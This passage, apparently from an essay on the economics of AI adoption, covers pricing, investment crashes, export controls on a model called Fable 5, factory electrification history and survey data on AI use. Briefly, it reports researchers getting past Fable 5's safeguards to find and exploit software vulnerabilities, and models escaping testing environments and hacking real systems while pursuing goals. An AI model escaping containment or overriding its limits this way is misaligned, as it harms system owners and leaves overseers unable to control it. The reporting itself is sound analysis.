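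It is unclear how long the lowest prices can last. An unnamed industry insider told Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of the electricity needed to produce the tokens. If so, those prices leave little money for chips and even less for training the next model. The developer of a closed model could raise its prices, and its customers would have to pay or leave. If the weights are open, other companies can run the model and compete to sell it, although they too must cover their hardware and power. A wholesaler that relies on an open-weight model is therefore fairly unlikely to lose access to it, but has no guarantee that anyone will pay to train a successor.

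### Railways, fibre and data centres

Investors' mistakes can also make supply cheap. In the 1840s British investors financed more railways than the traffic could pay for, and railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850. In the late 1990s American telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use. Two of the largest builders, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002. The railways and cables remained, and later users got capacity at prices too low to have justified building it.

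Bankruptcy makes capacity cheap because the new owner doesn't need to earn a return on the original cost. If a network costs $10 billion to build and its owners want a return of 10 per cent a year, they need to earn $1 billion a year after running costs. If they fail and someone buys the network for $1 billion, the new owner needs only $100 million a year and can charge much less. The original shareholders and lenders lose the other $9 billion. Most of the people who later watched films over cheap fibre had not contributed to it, while many employees of the failed companies lost their jobs, and some lost savings invested in the companies' shares.

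A crash in AI investment would probably leave less behind than the railway and fibre crashes did. Fibre and railway embankments last for decades, but AI chips become outdated within a few years. The chips also use a lot of electricity, which any new owner would still have to pay for after a bankruptcy. Buildings and power grid connections would keep their value longer.

In November 2026 the Bank of England warned about how companies are financing this construction. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects the largest cloud companies to more than double their bond issues this year, to over $305 billion, or about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) gives a broader figure of slightly more than $4 trillion, which includes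 leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit as well as debt already issued. Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) points out that the Bank was not predicting a loss of that size. The Bank was concerned that the financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so that trouble in one place could spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a company that spends the money on its chips.

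If investors withdrew, small firms experimenting with AI might suffer before they benefited. Developers that were selling below their full costs would have to raise prices or limit use, and construction would slow. Cheap second-hand capacity would come later, after owners had accepted their losses. Pension savers and others who never chose to invest in AI could also lose money.

### When a model is suddenly unavailable

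A low price does not help a firm that cannot buy the model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

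Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government's case was also hard to assess. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordering the suspension gave no details of the security concern.

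Anthropic's other models remained available, so the withdrawal mainly affected people trying things that only the newest model could do. For most of them, losing a three-day-old model for 19 days only delayed their work. The possibility of another withdrawal matters more, especially to a firm that has finished its trial and is deciding whether to change its business.

Suppose a tool would be worth $400,000 to the wholesaler, but the wholesaler would have to spend $300,000 reorganising its work around the tool. With reliable supply, it gains $100,000. If there is a 30 per cent chance of losing the model before the tool produces any value, and no other model can replace it, the wholesaler's expected loss is $20,000 and it should not go ahead. If it could switch to another model for $30,000, its expected gain would be $91,000. Having a substitute removes most of the risk, which supports Nadella's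 advice to keep models replaceable, though a firm at the frontier may not have one.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the government, at first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations that federal officials had vetted. Limits like this directly reduce the number of organisations looking for uses. If 20 organisations search independently instead of 1,000, the best idea they find will score about 1.87 standard deviations above the average instead of 3.24. The loss is temporary if wider access follows soon, but the chosen organisations get a head start.

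Firms also find it hard to plan for future limits. In early August, the administration reportedly completed a framework for frontier models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

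### Safety reasons for limiting access

Some experiments could injure people who have no say in them. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers' safeguards and testing determine whether people can misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Amodei also thinks that keeping control of a model depends partly on developers' willingness to hold it back when something looks wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that models from several developers escaped their internal testing environments during the summer, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal.

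Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Separately, it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the training delay does not affect the models already on sale.

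Holding back a finished model prevents outsiders from trying it. Delaying the next model gives them more time to find uses for the ones they already have, and they have probably not found them all. But a long halt to AI research could make experiments more expensive than they would otherwise be, because some of that research makes models cheaper to run.

A pause on release could also help the developer find uses first, if its employees can use a model that customers cannot buy. Anthropic has limited this advantage at least once by delaying full internal use of a frontier model. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving future models. As Lotz describes it, that wait would not stop employees from trying out applications.

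Safeguards cause smaller disruptions every day. The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5's return blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to refuse many requests that were probably harmless in order to catch more of the dangerous ones. When a filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, so an experimenter knows that the filter caused the problem, not the idea. A firm building security software will meet these refusals far more often than a plumbing wholesaler will.

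Analysts disagree about whether these limits go too far. Stratfor warns that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers Anthropic's steps much too small. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. If Lifland is right about the danger, the value of undiscovered uses such as new office software matters little by comparison. If the danger is closer to the misuse of particular abilities, narrow filters and staged releases could prevent much of the harm without restricting most experiments.

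Neither approach works well once a developer has published a model's weights. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control at that point. Both the wholesaler and someone who wants to use the model for an attack can keep using it, whatever its developer or a government later decides.

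## How general-purpose technologies spread, from electricity to AI

Firms can have a technology for decades before it raises their productivity much. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but output per hour of work did not surge until the 1920s. People who expect AI to spread slowly often cite this delay, so it matters what caused it and who eventually worked out how to use the motors well.

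### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel powered all the machines. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) cites estimates that turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, a whole room of machines could stop.

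Factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. For about a decade, manufacturers mostly put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way.

During the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. One department could shut down while the others kept working, and its machines no longer had to line up with those in neighboring departments. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very hard to power from one central shaft.

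The last step was unit drive, with a separate motor on every machine. A few manufacturers tried it before 1900, but it became the usual arrangement only in the 1920s. It cost more to install because each motor had to be powerful enough for its machine's heaviest load, whereas a motor shared by a group of machines only had to handle their average load. The separate motors often needed five to seven times as much capacity in total.

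Many early buyers wanted to save coal. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production, so the saving came to less than 1 per cent of total costs. Factories gained far more from being able to change their layout. Without overhead shafts, they could place machines in the order the work passed through them and install cranes to move it. Rooms became brighter and cleaner, and machines ran at steadier speeds. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that factories often produced 20 to 30 per cent more with the same space, machinery and workers.

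### Who redesigned the factory

Electrical companies saw some of these possibilities early. General Electric was probably the first to use group drive on a large scale, in its own works at Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors served about 40 workshops. In 1893 it competed with Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske to electrify a textile mill in South Carolina. The other two companies proposed large motors to turn the usual long shafts. General Electric's salesman, S. B. Paine, proposed 17 smaller motors on the ceiling, each driving a group of machines. His plan would put less dirt into the air, and his motors would not throw sparks into a room full of lint. The mill's owners chose his bid even though it was the most expensive.

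Customers then found benefits that the sellers had not promised. An engineer at Crocker-Wheeler, another maker of electrical equipment, recalled that many factories had bought motors because the company promised to cut their coal bills. Those factories discovered other savings, which did much more than the coal savings to spread electric drive. Sales engineers began to promote these other savings to new customers. Managers also compared results at meetings of engineering societies. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

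Unit drive also depended on toolmakers and power companies. Toolmakers had traditionally built machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their models to take individual motors. Power companies supplied advice as well as electricity. In 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation work free of charge. This help was useful because changing the motors alone would not automatically increase a factory's output.

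Suppliers therefore contributed a good deal to the redesign. General Electric could learn from running a large factory itself, much as an AI developer can learn what programmers need by employing them. But the largest benefit was discovered in customers' factories, and suppliers contributed to it mainly by spreading the idea from one factory to the next.

### The long wait for higher productivity

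The table combines Devine's figures on electric power with the productivity indexes he reproduces for American manufacturing.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

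Output per hour grew by only 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919, although electricity's share of factory power more than doubled. Over the next ten years, output per hour grew by 72 per cent. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports a similar acceleration in manufacturing's total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined. It rose by 0.2 per cent a year in the first decade and by 5.3 per cent a year in the second. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause was probably something they had in common.

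Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, argued in 1990 that the delay happened largely because old factories still worked. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article, quotes his explanation that replacing "still serviceable manufacturing plants" was unprofitable. Many owners waited until they needed a new factory, and the 1920s were a good time to build one.

Cheap power also came late. In 1909 manufacturers themselves generated the electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity. By 1919, after large steam turbines and regional networks had lowered the price, they bought the electricity for 57 per cent of that capacity from power companies. Small firms that had once rented a floor in a larger building, with shaft power included, could now run their own motors.

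Other changes in the 1920s make it hard to isolate the effect of electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 real industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to both these changes and electrification, with help from heavy investment. Industries that electrified more also saw larger gains in output per unit of capital, which suggests that electricity contributed. But nobody knows how long the delay would have lasted without the war, or how large the surge would have been if labour had stayed cheap.

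### The productivity J-curve

Computers produced a similar puzzle. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that productivity statistics are wrong in a predictable way whenever a new general-purpose technology arrives.

Economists calculate growth in total factor productivity as a remainder:

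productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

To benefit from a general-purpose technology, a firm has to train people, write new procedures and reorganise its work. The results are a kind of capital because they help the firm for years, but economic statistics mostly omit them, both from output when the firm creates them and from inputs when it uses them.

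Suppose the plumbing wholesaler uses 100 units of labour to produce 100 units of output. In its first year with the ordering tool, staff spend 10 units of labour working out new routines. In the second year, everyone goes back to serving customers, and the routines contribute 5 units of output.

| | Measured output | Measured productivity | Productivity with the routines included |
|---|---|---|---|
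| Before the tool | 100 | 1.00 | 100 / 100 = 1.00 |
| First year | 90 | 0.90 | (90 + 10) / 100 = 1.00 |
| Second year | 105 | 1.05 | 105 / (100 + 5) = 1.00 |

The wholesaler's efficiency doesn't change, but its measured productivity falls by 10 per cent and then rises by about 17 per cent. On a graph, the measurement error dips and then climbs in a J shape. This error stops distorting growth rates once firms invest in new routines at a steady pace.

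Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate the hidden capital from share prices. If investors value firms at far more than their equipment would cost to replace, and the gap is larger for firms with more computers, some of the gap probably reflects the training and new processes that came with the computers. In the version of their paper published in 2021, they found that American productivity was 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017 once such assets were counted. But high share prices could also reflect market power or investors' optimism, and the estimate covers computer hardware and software in general, in the years before ChatGPT.

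The J-curve explains how a valuable technology can look disappointing at first. But a technology that never becomes valuable would look disappointing too, so weak productivity figures today do not show that strong ones will follow. Heavy spending by firms on retraining and new processes would be better evidence. The technology's users bear most of that spending because it pays for co-invention.

### Do countries need to lead?

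In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains lasting economic strength more by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than by inventing it first or dominating the industry that produces it. In his view, a country needs many ordinary engineers and technicians who can adapt the technology to different trades, as well as a few brilliant inventors.

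Japan's experience with electricity fits this theory quite well. Its factories relied entirely on borrowed technology, yet by 1930 they had switched to electric power more completely than American factories had. David and Wright describe how small Japanese match factories survived competition from two large new companies by using German machines with small electric motors. A country that adopts a technology later can also avoid some of the pioneer's mistakes.

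A high rate of adoption is a poor guide to how much a country will gain from a technology. By the end of the 1930s, British factories had about the same share of electric power as American ones, but British manufacturing productivity had grown by only 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937, far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American firms were more used to coping with high wages, and that American high schools supplied workers who could easily learn new routines. Ding also stresses skills, so the British case does not refute him.

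The main objection to applying Ding's theory to AI is that a country that leads in AI may refuse to sell its best models, whereas Japan could buy or copy electric motors. In June, for example, the American government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. If AI also speeds up AI research, the leader could pull further ahead while others are still learning to use older models. Open-weight models weaken the objection because no government can easily withdraw them, but only if they stay close enough to the frontier to do the same work.

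### How many businesses and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI regularly since September 2023. The share that reported using it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent at the start to about 10 per cent by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). When the bureau then began asking about AI "in any business function", the figure rose to about 18 per cent.

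On the broader question, the share had risen to 25.0 per cent by the time of a December 2026 Goldman Sachs report, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The report also found that 28.2 per cent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. That may be an underestimate, because actual use was 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

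Other surveys give very different numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that about 70 per cent of firms used AI. But the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and more than 80 per cent of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A firm that reports using AI may depend on it for very little of its work.

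Survey results also depend on how often employees must use AI to be counted as users. The polling company Gallup found that in August 2026, 53 per cent of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent every day. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, published by Gallup, put daily use at 13 per cent in February. In workplaces that had introduced AI, 65 per cent of employees said in May that it had helped their productivity. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that these benefits seem to come mainly in individual tasks, with less change in how whole workplaces operate, which resembles the stage when factories had replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts.

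### What ChatGPT's business customers do with it

Surveys rely on what people remember and choose to report. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) instead examines records of what customers did with ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organisations. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, which paid the other two as contractors.

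The records cover organisations that adopted the product between January 2024 and March 2026. To compare them fairly, the researchers looked at each one six months after adoption. They had job titles for at least some users at 1,764 organisations, which sent 17.4 million messages. For 973 of these organisations, software sorted 8.7 million messages into 60 kinds of task, and no researcher read individual messages. In a separate comparison, the researchers matched American public companies' product accounts with their financial reports.

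The number of tokens the product generated rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. About half of the increase came from organisations that were already customers in June 2025, whose use rose about fourfold. Longer answers could explain some of this growth, because wordier replies raise the token count even when they are no more useful.

The public companies that adopted the product were much larger than those without an account. Their median revenue in 2024 was $2.28 billion, compared with $210 million, and their median number of employees was 2,934, compared with 424. Within the same industry and year, companies in the top 5 per cent by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt than other companies. Adoption was also more likely among companies that had spent more per employee on research, or on the broad category of costs that includes sales and management. Chatterji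 and colleagues suggest that such companies may be better at finding good uses for AI and fitting it into their work. They warn that these are correlations, and that some companies counted as non-adopters may use another developer's product.

In the average organisation, engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11 per cent of weekly users, executives about 9 per cent, and finance and marketing staff about 5 per cent each. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same organisation. These figures do not show which kinds of worker were most likely to take up AI, because job titles were often missing and the researchers did not know how many people each organisation employed in each role.

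More than half of active users had ChatGPT help with documents or technical writing in a given week, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. Many also used it for research, planning, legal questions, data analysis or finance. Writing, technical work and drafting messages accounted for much of the usage, even in very different industries, but a substantial share fell outside the largest categories.

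### Is AI use spread out or concentrated?

AI use is concentrated in larger businesses. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a more detailed Census survey that ran from November 2025 to early 2026. About 117,000 businesses replied, roughly 10 per cent of those asked. They found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in some part of the business, but those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, between 50 and 60 per cent used AI.

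Small firms are not catching up. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people around the world about AI agents. In it, 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 per cent.

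This is a problem for the ecosystem argument, which relies on small firms to look for uses in parts of the economy that large ones ignore. Small manufacturers welcomed electricity from power companies because they could not afford their own generators. Small firms can rent the same AI models as large ones, so access is unlikely to be the main obstacle. They may lack the staff or time to work out how to use the models, and the smallest may also have fewer tasks that AI can help with.

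AI use is also uneven across industries and types of work. In May 2026, 39.7 per cent of information businesses used AI, compared with about 14 per cent of retailers. Wholesalers also lag, so the plumbing firm with its ordering tool would be unusual. Businesses with AI most often use it for sales and marketing (52 per cent), strategy and business development (45 per cent) and IT (41 per cent), and rarely for production or distribution. More than half use it in three or fewer parts of the business. Writing and editing is by far the most common use of generative AI among workers, at 85 per cent, followed by searching for information and analysing documents.

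Coding stands out more when AI works with less supervision. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12 per cent of McKinsey's respondents were expanding their use of agents in IT and 10 per cent in software engineering, compared with 3 per cent in manufacturing. But the share for knowledge management was also high, at 11 per cent. The ChatGPT records probably understate coding, because they omit other developers' tools and the software that companies build on OpenAI's models.

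People in many occupations use AI, but mostly for a few kinds of desk work, and large firms use it most. The valuable uses may not be as concentrated. If a wholesaler found a profitable new way to predict which parts would fail, a survey might record it as data analysis, in the same category as thousands of routine spreadsheets.

### Counting applications instead of firms

Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that researchers should classify individual applications, because one firm may have several completely different ones. He classifies them by whether the application is new to its market and whether the firm built or bought the AI system. The examples below apply his scheme to plumbing wholesalers.

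| | Others in the market already do this | Nobody in the market has done this |
|---|---|---|
| Firm buys the AI | Adoption: staff use a chatbot to write emails | Co-invention: the first tool that identifies broken valves from customers' photographs, using a bought model |
| Firm builds the AI | Internalisation: the firm trains its own model to forecast sales, although it could buy one | Innovation: the firm develops a new kind of model for a task nobody has automated |

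Castellacci also classifies applications by purpose (cutting costs, winning customers or searching for new knowledge) and by whether the AI analyses data, recognises things such as images or generates content. He expects more novel uses to require costlier reorganisation, and he expects firms to find it easier to prove that AI has cut costs than that it has helped them search for something new. Cautious managers may therefore approve familiar uses first. Only four of the 44 recent studies he reviewed recorded what firms were using AI for.

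One of his examples is the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and connected it to 200,000 pages of records from past projects in which its consultants had moved clients from one business software system to another. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. Competitors can buy the same assistant but not KPMG's archive. A survey that records only whether a firm uses AI would count KPMG the same as a firm that uses a chatbot to edit emails.

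### Will AI spread faster than electricity did?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because people, organisations and laws change slowly even if models improve quickly. They cite the electrification of factories as a precedent. They also expect firms and regulators to be cautious where errors could do serious harm.

Critics of this view point out that AI is delivered as software. To electrify, a manufacturer had to buy motors, install them and perhaps put up a new building, but most offices already have the computers they need to use AI. Improvements to AI also reach every customer at once, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to buy a better motor to benefit from it. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT use accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers, which suggests a cause other than gradual learning, possibly a better product.

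The critics' more important point is that AI can do some of the work of integration. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI model can write the code that connects it to an old database, draft new procedures and help train the staff. KPMG's assistant, for example, makes it easier to change a client's business software. Such help might also have sped up the slow move away from mainframes that Bresnahan and Greenstein studied.

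How much time this saves depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a reorganisation takes five years and AI makes the technical work ten times faster. If the technical work takes four of the five years, the project now takes 1.4 years. If it takes one year and the other four are spent negotiating with staff, settling who is liable for mistakes and winning customers' trust, the project still takes 4.1 years. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest in the second situation. AI might help with negotiations too, but the people involved still have to agree to the new terms themselves.

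Adoption figures do not settle whether AI is spreading faster than electricity did. A quarter of American businesses use AI four years after the release of ChatGPT, while electric motors took about 26 years to reach a quarter of factory power. But the electricity figure measures how much of the work motors did, whereas the Census Bureau's definition would have counted a factory with a single motor as a user. If the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey work 40 hours a week, they use AI for less than 4 per cent of that time, which is closer to electricity's share of factory power in 1899. Hours are a crude measure too, since an AI agent can work while its user does something else.

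The history of electricity shows that a large gain can follow a long delay. It doesn't establish that AI will produce such a gain, since economists study electricity partly because it succeeded. It also can't be used to predict how long any gain from AI would take, because electricity's delay depended on durable buildings, slow improvements in power supply and a world war.

The history of factory electrification also suggests that change may come faster through new firms. Power companies found it easier to sell unit drive to manufacturers who were building new plants than to those who already generated their own electricity. New firms can likewise design their work around AI from the start, and they don't need a new building to do so. Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning, who found that start-ups built around AI are smaller than comparable firms, have fewer layers of management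 and employ a larger share of engineers. If firms like these win customers from older competitors, AI could change an industry before most of its established firms have reorganised.

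## Who found the main uses of generative AI so far

The best evidence of who thought of each use of AI comes from the people involved, several of whom have described what they did. Adoption figures show only how many people use AI. The table lists ten prominent uses, roughly in the order that someone first showed they worked. Others may have tried some of them earlier without leaving a record.

| Use | Who first showed that it worked | Who made it a product | What the model developers expected |
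|---|---|---|---|
| AI companions | Luka, a start-up, 2017; Jason Rohrer with GPT-3, 2020 | Luka (Replika); Rohrer (Project December) | OpenAI restricted Rohrer's version |
| Open-ended text games | Nick Walton, a student, 2019 | Walton's company, Latitude | OpenAI's public warnings were about fake news |
| Completing code | Independent tools such as TabNine | GitHub, with OpenAI, 2021 | OpenAI trained a model for it |
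| Step-by-step prompting | Users of GPT-3, 2020 | Model developers, who built it into later models | Nobody predicted it |
| General conversation | Programmers chatting with OpenAI's models | OpenAI (ChatGPT), 2022 | OpenAI expected people to like it, but not so many |
| AI code editors | Anysphere, a start-up, 2023 | Anysphere (Cursor) | OpenAI's start-up fund invested early |
| Coding agents | Independent programmers, 2023 | Anthropic (Claude Code), 2025, among others | Anthropic expected coding, but not all the other work |
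| Personal agents | Peter Steinberger, 2025 | Steinberger, who gave it away (OpenClaw) | Developers were already building agents |
| Deciphering old letters | Specialists, then individuals in 2026 | Nobody; people use general models | Unclear |
| Research mathematics | Model developers and mathematicians | Mostly the developers themselves | A long-standing goal |

### A text game and its players

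In spring 2019 Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, wanted a computer to improvise stories like a Dungeon Master in the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. At a hackathon he built a game, AI Dungeon, on GPT-2, OpenAI's new text model. According to *2019*, a history of the game, its stories made little sense, but a few thousand people played it. OpenAI was withholding the full-size model because it feared people would use it for fake news and impersonation. After OpenAI released that model in November, Walton rebuilt the game around it, and 100,000 people played within a week.

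This success nearly ended the project, because each new session copied five gigabytes of data at a cost of 30 to 40 cents, and the bill reached $50,000 in three days. Walton's university laboratory paid until it could no longer afford to, and then fans found a way to share the files among themselves. Walton told Harris (2020), in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, that he had turned the game into a start-up because it needed a steady income. He had not needed OpenAI's approval, since anyone could download the model.

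The game's players and other early users then made a more important discovery. The much larger GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication, but it could often get the answer if they wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. *NN Inner Monologue*, by Gwern, a writer who followed these experiments as they happened, dates the discovery to July 2020, when the game's paying subscribers could use the model.

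Gwern explains the improvement with a calculation. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it gets the whole problem right 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). If the steps are easier and it gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it gets the whole problem right 95 per cent of the time.

About 18 months later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in experiments that this kind of prompting helped large models with mathematics word problems, common-sense reasoning and symbol manipulation. By 2023 developers routinely trained models on step-by-step answers. Several groups found the technique independently, so the academic work may owe little to the game. Still, the players were early, and they were trying to get more out of a game rather than improve AI. They had no way to charge for what they found, and the developers who later used it gained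 far more than the players did.

### Why nobody else built ChatGPT

In January 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that outside programmers had been able to use the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months before OpenAI released its own chatbot. OpenAI thought people would want to talk to the model and had urged programmers to build a product for that, but "people wouldn't quite do it" (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). This counts against the ecosystem argument, because many independent programmers had the technology and OpenAI's encouragement and still missed its most popular use.

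A reader who commented on the transcript pointed out that OpenAI had long prohibited most of the interesting uses of chatbots. Rohrer, an independent game designer, ran into this problem with Project December, a website he built with GPT-3 in 2020, where anyone could chat with a ready-made character or design a new one. One man used it to imitate his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. NDTV reports that when OpenAI learned of the project, it told Rohrer to restrict the chatbot or shut it down, and also wanted him to add an automated monitoring tool. He refused, and OpenAI withdrew his access. Futurism reproduces his angry post about the decision, dated 1 September 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT appeared.

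At least one outsider, Rohrer, saw the appeal of open-ended conversation well before 2022, but OpenAI stopped him. OpenAI had reason to be careful, since a chatbot that imitates a dead partner could harm a grieving person, and a monitoring tool might have caught some of that harm. Altman could still be right that programmers missed an opportunity in 2022, because Rohrer's project ran on an older model than ChatGPT and OpenAI may have relaxed its rules by then.

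According to *Reflections* (Altman, 2025), OpenAI watched people use its "playground", a web page for trying out its models, and saw that programmers enjoyed chatting with the models there. It built ChatGPT around that behaviour. This is a clear example of a model developer finding a product before other firms did by observing how its customers used its models.

OpenAI still did not foresee how popular ChatGPT would be. John Schulman, who led the team that developed it, told Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that nobody at OpenAI was very excited about it, partly because the company had already trained the stronger GPT-4. Some 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tested the chatbot and liked it, but none raved about it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

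Before the launch, OpenAI staff had debated whether to narrow the product to one purpose, such as meetings, writing or coding. They kept it general so users could work out for themselves what to do with it. Schulman thinks this helped it spread, because people showed one another how to use it and picked up ideas that way. OpenAI deserves the credit for the product, but users found many of the uses that made it valuable.

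### How coding tools developed

Software engineers should be good at foreseeing what other software engineers will want, and the history of AI coding tools mostly supports this. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, runs a website where programmers store and share code. According to GitHub (2023), its staff discussed about every six months whether to try generating code automatically, and always concluded that the models were not good enough. After GPT-3 came out in June 2020, OpenAI gave GitHub access to it, and GitHub's engineers began testing it on coding tasks. AI Engineer, summarising a talk by GitHub's Mario Rodriguez, describes an internal paper from that August, on whether an automated programmer was fact or fiction, as one of the starting points for GitHub Copilot.

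Bouchard reports that GPT-3 solved none of the Python problems in OpenAI's test until the company trained it further on code. In 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which used a model that OpenAI had trained in this way. GitHub knew how programmers worked, and OpenAI could change the model more than an outside firm renting it could have.

Many other people had the same idea. TabNine was already completing lines of code. One programmer who tried it in 2020 found it barely useful but expected later versions to transform programming, and suggested designing a code editor from scratch around models like GPT-3. Anysphere, founded by four MIT students, released such an editor, Cursor, in 2023.

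Model developers then moved further into coding themselves. Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025, began as an experiment by one of its engineers, Boris Cherny. It can read a whole project, edit files and run programs with little supervision. Independent programmers had published simpler tools for the same purpose in 2023. Anthropic's customers soon used Claude Code for tasks unrelated to programming, such as sorting files and preparing documents. The company followed its users' lead, as OpenAI had with ChatGPT, and released Cowork, a version for office work, in January 2026.

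### Personal agents, ciphers and mathematics

In November 2025 Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published a free AI agent, later named OpenClaw, that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. It can read a user's email, manage a calendar and operate other software. Large developers already had agents, but his let users give it access to more of their files and accounts than a cautious company might have allowed. This made it more useful but also easier for attackers to exploit. OpenAI hired him in February 2026.

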